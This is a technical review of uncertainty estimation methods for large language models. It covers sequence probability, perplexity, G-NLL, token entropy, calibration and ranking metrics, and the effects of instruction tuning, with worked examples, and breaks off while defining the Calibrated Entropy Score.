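# Entropy and Chain-of-Embedding Methods for Estimating Uncertainty in Large Language Models

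## Token probabilities, hidden states and how an uncertainty score is judged

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It produces an answer by repeating this step, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Uncertainty estimation, also called uncertainty quantification, attaches a number to each answer. An uncertainty score should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong, and a confidence score should be lower. A system with a good score can withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) describes two equally accurate models in clinical triage. One sets its uncertain cases aside for a clinician, while the other queues a life-threatening case behind a routine one and reports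 strong confidence in both.

The score that requires the least computation is the probability the model assigned to the words it wrote. Other estimators use the entropy (roughly, the spread) of the model's probabilities, the disagreement in meaning among several answers to the same question, or the vectors inside the network. Some use the path those vectors take from layer to layer, called the "chain of embeddings". Researchers disagree about whether any of these estimators predicts correct answers better than the probability alone.

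### From a prompt to a probability

The standard design for a language model is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feedforward network. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, so the vector for "it" in a sentence about a chicken and a road can draw on the vectors for "chicken" and "road". The feedforward network then processes each token's vector separately.

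Both parts add their output to the existing vector and do not overwrite it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the rule for one token as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feedforward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state: the vector that represents the token at layer $\ell$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* introduced the chain of embeddings, count from layer 0, the input vector, up to layer $L$, the last. A model with 32 layers therefore has 33 hidden states for every token it reads or writes.

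The model predicts the next token directly from only the last hidden state at the current position. It multiplies this state by what *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the unembedding matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. The 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

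A decoding method then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, here "all". Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability, so "the" would be chosen a third of the time. Most systems sample with a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. The model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again, until it produces a token that marks the end. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so any estimator that compares several answers to one question has to sample.

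### Three scores for one answer

Suppose a model is asked "Which river flows through Vienna?" and answers "The Danube." The answer consists of three tokens, "The", "Danube" and the full stop, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. Each was the most likely token at its position.

Maximum probability is the probability of the model's most likely token, option or sequence, used as a confidence score. It is simplest to apply to multiple-choice questions. Eusebi and colleagues apply the softmax to only the logits of the letters A to D and take the largest result. A free-text answer has one maximum per token position, so using this score also requires choosing a way to combine the maxima into one number. For example, averaging maxima of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.73.

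Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) = 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.36$$

In this formula $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $L$ the number of tokens in the answer (not of layers). *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) uses one minus this product as the uncertainty score, 0.64 here, and calls it maximum sequence probability. The name is slightly inaccurate because greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which does not guarantee the most probable answer overall. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) cites work with beam search, which keeps several partial answers during generation and finds more probable sequences.

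Perplexity corrects for length. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\right) = \exp\left(\frac{0.693 + 0.105 + 0.223}{3}\right) \approx 1.41$$

A perplexity of 1 would mean that every token had probability 1. A perplexity of 1.41 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.41 equally likely tokens.

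The correction matters because every factor in the product is below one, so sequence probability shrinks as an answer grows. "The Danube." has a sequence probability of 0.36 and a perplexity of 1.41. A ten-token answer whose tokens all have probability 0.9 has a slightly worse sequence probability, 0.35, but a clearly better perplexity, 1.11. The two scores therefore rank the answers in opposite order. Neither ranking is obviously right, because a longer answer contains more places to go wrong but also more tokens that have nothing to do with the fact in question.

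Definitions vary slightly between papers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) defines the sequence-probability score as the negative logarithm of the product of the token probabilities, and its perplexity omits the final exponential. Logarithms and exponentials preserve order, so these differences don't affect comparisons between answers. They would matter to someone reading the score as a probability.

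### Calibration and ranking

An uncertainty score can be judged on its calibration and its ranking, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) requires both to be good. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Ranking, which many papers call discrimination, requires only that wrong answers get worse scores than correct ones.

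The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right, and a score gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. All the answers fall in one bin with a gap of zero, so calibration is perfect, but the score can't distinguish the 30 wrong answers from the right ones. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) notes that a constant equal to the average rate is calibrated by definition, and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a ranking measure alongside calibration error partly because of this case.

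A score can also rank answers perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If the 70 right answers get a confidence of 0.25 and the 30 wrong ones get 0.15, every right answer ranks above every wrong one, but the calibration error is 0.57. Real scores show milder versions of this mismatch. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested many estimators on the small model Llama-3.2-1B. On one benchmark, semantic entropy (a score based on the meanings of sampled answers) reached 76.87 out of 100 for ranking, with a calibration error of 45.33. Mean token entropy reached only 58.13 for ranking, but its calibration error was lower, at 24.67.

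Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Vashurin and colleagues take a set of answers of known quality and fit a curve that converts raw uncertainty into expected quality. Their preferred method, isotonic regression, keeps the curve monotonic, which preserves the order of the answers. (A simpler version, which assigns each bin its average quality, can change the order.) A conversion that preserves order cannot fix a bad ranking, because it never moves a right answer ahead of a wrong one. Comparing estimators by ranking is also practical because some scores, such as an entropy or the length of a path through the layers, are not on a scale from 0 to 1. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a ranking measure for a similar reason, since its confidence signals could order answers well even if their values were not meaningful as probabilities.

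### AUROC, FPR95 and AURC on five answers

Three ranking measures recur in the literature, and five invented answers are enough to compute them all.

| Answer | Uncertainty score | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | right |
| B | 0.30 | right |
| C | 0.45 | wrong |
| D | 0.60 | right |
| E | 0.80 | wrong |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a random incorrect one. Three correct answers (A, B and D) and two incorrect ones (C and E) make six pairs. A and B each score below both C and E, while D scores below E but above C. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that incorrect answers tend to get lower uncertainty scores than correct ones. Some papers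 multiply the AUROC by 100.

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives tied pairs half credit, so a constant score gets exactly 0.5. The pair-counting formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only strict wins, so a constant score would get 0 if the formula were read literally. The difference matters little for perplexity, which almost never produces ties, but more for scores that count how many of a few sampled answers agree.

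AUROC can equivalently be defined as the area under a curve, which is where the "curve" in its name comes from. Each point on the curve corresponds to a threshold, and every answer on the confident side of that threshold is accepted. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) defines the true positive rate as the share of right answers that are accepted and the false positive rate as the share of wrong answers that are accepted. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold.

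FPR95 is the false positive rate at one point on that curve, where the threshold accepts 95% of the right answers. Lower is better. With only three right answers, reaching 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold must be D's score of 0.60. Of the two wrong answers, that threshold accepts C and rejects E, so FPR95 is 50%. FPR95 is a harsh measure because a few right answers with poor scores can move the threshold a long way. Wang and colleagues tested maximum probability on mathematics questions with seven models and found an average AUROC of 64.99 and an average FPR95 of 81.41. On average, then, accepting 95% of the right answers meant also accepting about four fifths of the wrong ones.

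AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, measures how often a system is wrong when it answers only the questions it is most confident about. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the error rate among them. As answers are added from most to least confident, the error rate is 0 with A alone, 0 with A and B, 1/3 with C added, 1/4 with D, and 2/5 with all five. AURC is the average of those five rates, about 0.20, and lower is better. Ranking the answers at random would give 0.40 on average, the error rate across all five.

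Unlike AUROC, AURC depends on how accurate the model is. Even an ideal score, which would rank A, B and D ahead of C and E, would get an AURC of 0.13 on these answers, because C and E are still counted at the highest coverage levels. Eusebi and colleagues report an AURC for maximum probability, multiplied by 100, of 3.85 for Llama-3.1-8B on the reading-comprehension set CosmosQA and 26.47 for the same model on the general-knowledge exam MMLU. Harder questions could produce much of that gap even if maximum probability ranked answers equally well on both sets. AURC therefore works well for comparing two scores on the same model and questions, but poorly for comparisons across different models or question sets.

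Vashurin and colleagues avoid this problem with the prediction rejection ratio, which divides an ordering's improvement over random ordering by the improvement an ideal ordering would bring. Random ordering scores 0, ideal ordering scores 1, and the ordering of the five answers scores about 0.75. The ratio also works when quality is graded on a scale, whereas AUROC needs every answer marked right or wrong. All of these measures treat the marks as correct, although the correctness function that assigns them also makes mistakes.

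### Doubt about the facts and variety in wording

In the Vienna example, the token "The" had a probability of 0.5. If the other half belonged to openings such as "It is the Danube" or plain "Danube", the low number reflects uncertainty about phrasing, with little uncertainty about the river. Suppose a second model gave "The" a probability of 1, "Danube" 0.45 and the full stop 0.8, with most of the remaining probability at the second position on "Rhine". Its uncertainty about the river is high, yet its sequence probability is still 0.36 and its perplexity 1.41.

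That is the main reason to suspect that token probabilities are an inadequate measure of uncertainty in free text. Vashurin and colleagues add that a model may split probability among several true statements, as when a biography could open equally well with a birthplace or a profession. Eusebi and colleagues call doubt about correctness "factual uncertainty" and the existence of several valid continuations "semantic uncertainty". The second term is easily confused with semantic entropy, which tries to ignore differences in wording and measure only differences in meaning.

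Multiple-choice questions remove most of the problem because the model has to answer with a letter, which is why Eusebi and colleagues use them. However, an uncertainty score can work well on multiple-choice answers and fail on full-sentence answers, or the reverse, so results from one format are weak evidence about the other.

### What each estimator needs

The estimators also differ in how much access to the model they require. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) separates white-box methods, which use a model's probabilities or internal vectors, from black-box methods, which use only its text. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) further divides white-box methods into those that need the probabilities of the written tokens, those that need the full distribution at each position, and those that read hidden states.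 Many commercial services return only text, so most of these estimators cannot be used with them.

Sampling requires extra computation, since ten answers take about ten times as much as one. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states, requires marked answers instead. Eusebi and colleagues used 8,000 of the 10,000 questions in each dataset to tune and fit their probes, and they fitted a separate probe for each pair of model and task. Methods that need no marked answers are called label-free.

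| Estimator | Answers per question | Token probabilities | Hidden states | Marked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, sequence probability, perplexity | one | those of the written tokens or options | no | no |
| Token entropy (spread of the next-token distribution) | one | full distribution at each position | no | no |
| Predictive entropy (spread over whole answers) | several | those of the written tokens | no | no |
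| Semantic entropy | several, plus a second model to compare meanings | those of the written tokens; a black-box version does without | no | no |
| Chain-of-Embedding scores | one | no | every layer | no |
| Probes | one | usually not | one or more layers | yes |

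## The view that the probability of the answer is enough

Researchers usually treat sequence probability as a baseline for new estimators. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue that it should be taken seriously as an estimator itself. They derive it from the same theory that justifies entropy, and they report that the probability of one answer predicts correctness at least as well as entropies computed from ten answers. If they are right, much of the extra computation in other estimators improves the estimates very little, at least for short factual answers.

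### From grading forecasts to measuring uncertainty

The argument starts from scoring rules, which statisticians use to grade forecasts. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on the forecast and the actual outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The forecaster's expected penalty is 0.61 for reporting 70% and 0.76 for exaggerating to 90%. A penalty of one minus the probability given to what happened would be improper, because the forecaster would do best by reporting 100%.

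The zero-one score depends only on the outcome that the forecast ranks as most likely. The penalty is 0 if that outcome happens and 1 if it doesn't. This rule is only weakly proper, because an honest forecast never has a higher expected penalty than an exaggerated one, but the two can tie. If the chance of rain is 70%, forecasts of 70% and 90% both have an expected penalty of 0.3.

A scoring rule becomes an uncertainty measure when the model's own distribution supplies the outcomes. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to a whole answer $y$ (leaving out the prompt for brevity). Draw an answer $y'$ from this distribution and compute the penalty the model should expect:

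$$U(p) = \sum_{y'} p(y')\, S(p, y')$$

With the logarithmic score, $S(p, y') = -\log p(y')$, and the sum becomes

$$U_{\log}(p) = -\sum_{y'} p(y') \log p(y') = H(p)$$

This is the Shannon entropy of the distribution over answers, known in this literature as predictive entropy. The same step applied to groups of answers with one meaning gives semantic entropy. With the zero-one score, the penalty is 0 for the most likely answer $y^*$ and 1 for every other answer, so only the others contribute:

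$$U_{0\text{-}1}(p) = \sum_{y' \neq y^*} p(y') = 1 - p(y^*)$$

Entropy and the probability of the top answer therefore come from one formula with two different penalties.

The choice between entropy and the zero-one measure matters when the less likely answers change. Suppose a model gives "Danube" a probability of 0.6 and four other rivers 0.1 each. The entropy is 1.23. If "Rhine" took the whole remaining 0.4, the entropy would fall to 0.67, but the zero-one measure would be 0.4 in both cases. Entropy better describes how varied the model's answers would be. But it is not obvious why variety among the alternatives should matter to whether "Danube" is right, since the chance of error under the model's probabilities is 0.4 either way. I think this is the strongest intuition behind the view, though it depends on the probabilities being roughly trustworthy.

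Both measures omit the second term of the derivation's full expected penalty, which accounts for the possibility that training produced the wrong model parameters. Estimating this term would require averaging over every plausible version of the model, so Aichberger and colleagues drop it, as most earlier work does. A model that has learned a falsehood from consistent but inaccurate training data can have low uncertainty on either measure.

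### One greedy answer in place of many samples

The quantity $-\log p(y^*)$ is called min-entropy. It ranks answers by confidence in the same order as $p(y^*)$ and is never larger than the Shannon entropy. In both versions of the river example, it is 0.51.

Finding the most likely answer exactly is not feasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible sequences of ten tokens. Aichberger and colleagues use the greedily decoded answer as an approximation and call its negative log-likelihood G-NLL:

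$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. For "The Danube.", with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, G-NLL is 1.02. Maximum sequence probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced as a baseline in 2023, ranks answers in the same order. The new parts are the justification and the requirements to use greedy decoding and not to divide by length.

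Entropy needs many samples because it is an average over the whole distribution, including rare answers that a small sample will miss. A maximum needs only one good find. Aichberger and colleagues make this precise with two bounds on the number of samples $N$ that is enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the true value with probability $1-\delta$. When the samples come directly from the model, the bounds are

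$$N_{\max} \geq \frac{1}{P_\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta} \qquad\qquad N_{\text{entropy}} \geq \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

where $P_\epsilon$ is the total probability of answers whose log-probability is within $\epsilon$ of the best, and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest log-probabilities of any answer. Suppose the near-best answers hold half the probability and log-probabilities span 10 units. For $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 95% certainty, 6 samples are enough for the maximum and 738 for the entropy.

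These bounds are worst-case guarantees, so an entropy estimate from ten samples may still be useful despite the second number. The bounds also don't cover greedy decoding, which doesn't sample. To test greedy decoding, Aichberger and colleagues ran a simulation with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and answers up to four tokens long, small enough to enumerate every possible answer. Over 2,000 random distributions, greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum probability, while entropy estimates still varied substantially even with several samples.

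### The test against ten samples

The experiment used three question-answering datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SVAMP (elementary mathematics) and NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google). Each model answered every question twice, once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence. The six models were Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each in a pre-trained and an instruction-tuned version. Falcon Mamba is a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer.

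G-NLL used one greedy answer. The five methods compared with it were versions of predictive and semantic entropy, each computed from ten sampled answers, with the sampling temperature tuned on separate questions. Short answers were marked in two separate ways, first by whether their word overlap with the reference (an F1 score) exceeded 0.5, and then by Llama-3.1 70B. Long answers were marked only by Llama-3.1 70B. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the three datasets, for a model where G-NLL does well and for the one where it does worst.

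| Model | Answers and marking | G-NLL | Best rival | G-NLL significantly better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, pre-trained | short, word overlap | 0.824 | 0.804 | yes |
| | short, model as judge | 0.726 | 0.719 | no |
| | long, model as judge | 0.649 | 0.600 | yes |
| Llama-3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | short, word overlap | 0.792 | 0.799 | no |
| | short, model as judge | 0.699 | 0.709 | no |
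| | long, model as judge | 0.562 | 0.600 | no |

G-NLL came first in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, answer length and marking method. Its lead over the best rival was significant in five of those 13, and also in the overall average (0.721 against 0.707). None of the five involved short answers judged by a model, where its leads ranged from 0.001 to 0.013. A system that answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest G-NLL would be right 72.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.0% for the best rival.

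That is a small advantage in accuracy, but the view doesn't depend on a large one. Even if the two scores were equally accurate, the probability of the answer would be preferable because it takes a tenth of the sampling and needs no second model to compare meanings. The experiment supports equal accuracy fairly well, except possibly for large instruction-tuned models.

A later study from the same Linz group is less favourable to G-NLL. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) averaged the ratings of several model judges and counted how often each estimator ranked in the top three on question answering. G-NLL did so in 37.5% of settings, and a length-normalised version of semantic entropy in 56.2%. G-NLL did perform well on code generation, where the answers are longer and correctness is measured by unit tests.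 They conclude that no estimator is best on every task. This is weaker than the claim that one probability is enough, but G-NLL remains a serious candidate.

### Scoring the weakest words

A product over all tokens treats a doubtful name and a doubtful comma alike. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, keep to one answer and its token probabilities but look for the place where the model was least sure. Their method has three steps:

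1. Join the tokens into words, splitting only at spaces, and average the token probabilities within each word.
2. Average these word confidences over every pair of neighbouring words.
3. Take the lowest pair average and use its negative logarithm as the uncertainty score.

A twenty-word answer might have eighteen words with probability 0.95 each and two neighbouring words, perhaps a person's name, with probability 0.2 each. Its perplexity is 1.23, slightly better than the 1.25 of an answer whose words all have probability 0.8. Lowest Span Confidence reverses the order, giving the first answer 1.61 and the second 0.22, where lower is better.

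In a very short answer, averaging can hide uncertainty. "The Danube." gets a score of 0.39 when its token probabilities are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, but only 0.21 when they are 1, 0.45 and 0.8, even though the uncertainty is then about the river itself. The full stop counts as part of "Danube." and raises that word's average probability, and the high probability of "The" raises the average across both words.

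Qiao and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. When they marked answers by similarity in meaning to a reference, Lowest Span Confidence had an average AUROC of 79.9 (out of 100), compared with 75.2 for the single least likely token and 62.1 for perplexity. Across two ways of marking answers, Lowest Span Confidence did significantly better than perplexity in 26 of 32 paired comparisons and significantly better than the least likely token in 19 of 32.

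Most of Lowest Span Confidence's advantage over perplexity comes from two reading-comprehension datasets, SQuAD and CoQA. With Llama-2-7B, perplexity scored 38.8 and 32.3 on them, worse than guessing, while Lowest Span Confidence scored 84.0 and 83.5. On TriviaQA, the two methods scored 82.5 and 82.6 with the same model. Some of the gap may come from the grading, which compares answers with short references and can count a correct but wordy answer as wrong.

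Qiao and colleagues also compared Lowest Span Confidence with evidential semantic entropy, a variant of semantic entropy that used six extra sampled answers, on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Lowest Span Confidence did better in 22 of 32 comparisons. On 100 questions, generating one answer per question took 11.2 seconds, while generating seven and comparing their meanings took 55.8 seconds.

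Results on longer text with human labels were much weaker. On 899 responses from RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions based on supplied material, Lowest Span Confidence scored 58.7, perplexity 47.3 and the least likely token 42.8. Averaging confidence over each sentence and taking the lowest average did better than all three, at 67.1. On the four question-answering sets, a single word worked about as well as a pair. Looking for the least confident part of a response therefore seems sound, but two words is not the right length in general.

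One of the RAGTruth responses contains the unsupported claim that France "opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War". The pair "opposed Indian" put this response at the 99.9th percentile of risk, while perplexity put it at the 39.5th. Another response gives oven instructions for hard-boiled eggs that appear nowhere in the source material, and both scores put it near the first percentile. Confidently worded errors like this one are a problem for the whole approach. When Qiao and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 10% of the sound responses, it caught 9.4% of the confidently worded hallucinations, about what random flagging would catch.

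Qiao and colleagues use the name G-NLL for the average negative log-probability per token, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does, so none of these results test G-NLL as defined above.

### Longer answers get lower probabilities

Because sequence probability shrinks as an answer grows, G-NLL tends to rise with length even when the extra words are harmless. Aichberger and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens, as perplexity does, but this made the ranking worse in all 18 combinations. For long answers from the pre-trained Llama-3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.649 to 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Ielanskyi and colleagues also found length normalisation harmful in almost every setting, apart from a test in which they shuffled the words of the source text.

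The proposed explanation is that most tokens in an answer are nearly certain, and the few unlikely ones carry the information about possible errors. A sum counts those few in full, but an average dilutes them more as the answer gets longer.

I find this plausible but incomplete. Length may predict which answers get marked wrong, and if so, a score that includes length would benefit whether or not it measures uncertainty. In the top-three count by Ielanskyi and colleagues, answer length alone did nearly as well as G-NLL, at 31.2% against 37.5%. The experiments show that dividing by length is a bad fix, but not that the length effect is harmless.

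### Wording and fact share one number

In free text, G-NLL can be high because the model is uncertain about the phrasing rather than the fact, a weakness it shares with every score based on token probabilities. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explicitly account for meaning. Their theory also includes a measure that does, the probability of the most likely meaning, but estimating it takes several samples, whereas G-NLL's main advantage is that it needs only one output.

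Part of the reply is that short answers leave little room for rephrasing, and G-NLL is strongest on them. For the pre-trained Llama-3.1 8B with a model as judge, G-NLL dropped from 0.726 on short answers to 0.649 on long ones. But semantic entropy, which is designed to ignore wording, dropped further, from 0.690 to 0.545. So confusion between wording and fact can't be the only thing that makes long answers difficult, and grouping ten samples by meaning did not solve the problem in this experiment.

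The objection still holds in principle. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are remarkably well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, although they are trained only to predict the next token. This suggests that the output distribution contains a good estimate of whether the answer is right. But calculating that estimate requires adding up the probabilities of the answer's different phrasings, and a single greedy answer provides only one of them.

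### What instruction tuning does to the probabilities

Developers turn a pre-trained (base) model into a chat assistant by instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback. If this training distorts the token probabilities, an uncertainty score computed only from those probabilities should become less reliable.

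Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They read confidence directly from the probabilities of the letters A to D. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised the expected calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the chat format that users normally see added another 2.7 points to that error.

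The models varied widely around these averages. With tuning and chat format together, the error rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. Asking each tuned model whether its answer was true, and using the probability it gave to "true", did not bring the error back to the base model's level for any of the six. Presenting the answer as the user's own reduced the error by 9.8 points on average, because the models were more confident in answers that appeared to be their own.

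*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports the same overconfidence whichever dataset is used for tuning, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) examines the problem across languages. In both, label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty, reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a tuning method that rewards the model according to its own token-level confidence and improves calibration without harming accuracy. Tuning therefore doesn't have to damage calibration. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), the problem persists because developers generally don't measure calibration and most benchmarks give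 "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

Defenders of token probability can reply that poorly calibrated probabilities may still rank answers well. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) makes this case for multiple-choice questions. For free text, the results of Aichberger and colleagues allow a rough check by comparing base models with their tuned versions, although the two versions give different answers and so make different errors. On short answers judged by a model, G-NLL's score barely changed with tuning for Llama-3.1 8B, from 0.726 to 0.722. For the 70B model, it fell from 0.723 to 0.699 on short answers and from 0.649 to 0.562 on long ones.

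Poor calibration does not explain that pattern well. In the MMLU test, tuning had damaged the calibration of the 8B model more than that of the 70B model, yet G-NLL lost more of its ranking ability on the 70B model. On long answers from the 70B model, the best sampling-based method rose from 0.571 to 0.600 while G-NLL fell. Two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend, but people mostly use tuned models, so this is the experiment's most worrying result for defenders of G-NLL.

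## The view that the spread of next-token probabilities says more

Sequence probability and perplexity use only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. At each position, the model also assigns a probability to every other token in its vocabulary, and token entropy uses all of these probabilities. Its supporters argue that the probabilities of the unchosen tokens help predict whether the answer is correct. In two published comparisons, entropy predicted correctness better than maximum probability, but by an average of only 0.4 to 1.7 AUROC points (out of 100), and the unchosen tokens account for only part of that difference.

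### Same peak, different spread

The entropy at position $t$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely, at about 11.5 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000.

The earlier river example also works at a single position. If "Danube" has probability 0.6 and "Rhine" has 0.4, the entropy is again 0.67 nats. If forty other tokens with probability 0.01 each replace "Rhine", the entropy rises to 2.15 nats. The maximum probability is 0.6 in both cases, and *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) gives its insensitivity to the other outcomes as the reason for using entropy.

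The two measures can also rank two cases in opposite orders. The forty-way spread is safer than an even split between two tokens by maximum probability (0.6 against 0.5), but less safe by entropy (2.15 against 0.69).

If the model's probabilities were accurate and only one token was right, maximum probability would rank predictions better than entropy. The case for entropy therefore depends on those probabilities being imperfect and on a wide spread indicating that the model lacks knowledge. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, argue similarly that the context leaves only a few plausible tokens when the training data support an answer well, but that the distribution loses its structure and entropy rises when the support is weak. This is plausible, but only experiments can show how often it happens.

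*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) points out that entropy describes a position, not the token written there. If "Danube" has a probability of 0.99 and random sampling picks a token with a probability of 0.01, the entropy is only 0.06, even though the chosen token was very unlikely. Entropy is therefore a safer guide with greedy decoding. Entropy also depends on the temperature. In the earlier example of "So long and thanks for", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 1.21 to 0.93, so scores are comparable only at the same temperature.

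Some commercial services return log-probabilities, but only for the most likely tokens. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) puts the missing probability into a single "other" token and describes the resulting entropies as probably slight underestimates. The size of the error depends on the spread. If a service returns twenty tokens, the entropy of the split between "Danube" and "Rhine" stays at 0.67, but the entropy of the forty-way spread falls from 2.15 to 1.51. The missing tokens matter most where entropy differs most from maximum probability.

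### From many positions to one score

An answer of twenty tokens has twenty entropies, which a score has to combine into one number. The usual choice is the mean, which dilutes a few uncertain tokens, as perplexity does. Suppose nineteen tokens have an entropy of 0.05 each, and one token, which starts a wrong name, has an entropy of 2.15. The mean is 0.155. Another answer, whose twenty tokens all have an entropy of 0.2, has a higher mean, so it is scored as more uncertain even though the model was never very uncertain at any token. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticises average entropy for hiding important local signals in long sequences.

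In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same loss of information with a different signal, the spread of a token's hidden states across layers. In the false sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", this signal jumps at "Portugal", but averaging over the sentence obscures the jump. They instead train a classifier on the whole sequence of values, which requires answers marked as correct or incorrect.

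Taking the maximum gives the answer with the wrong name a score of 2.15, compared with 0.2 for the mildly uncertain answer. But it ignores every other value, so a harmless choice about how to open the sentence can determine the score of the whole answer. The maximum also tends to rise with length, because a longer answer has more positions where a high value can occur.

The shape of the distribution keeps more detail than either number, but one name hardly changes it. In the twenty-token example, the median and the upper quartile are both 0.05, the same as without the name. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, has a similar problem, since one token in twenty can move the cumulative share by at most 0.05. When Villani and colleagues used this test to score individual answers, its median AUROC was 0.555, close to guessing. If the model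 is confident in the wrong name, entropy is low at that token too, and no way of combining the values will help detect the error.

### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Villani and colleagues propose a compromise between the mean and the maximum, called the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES). It has three steps:

1. Collect answers from the model, keep those that a judge marks as right, and pool the entropies of all their tokens.
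2. For any entropy $z$, let $\hat F_0(z)$ be the share of pooled values at or below $z$. This is the reference distribution.
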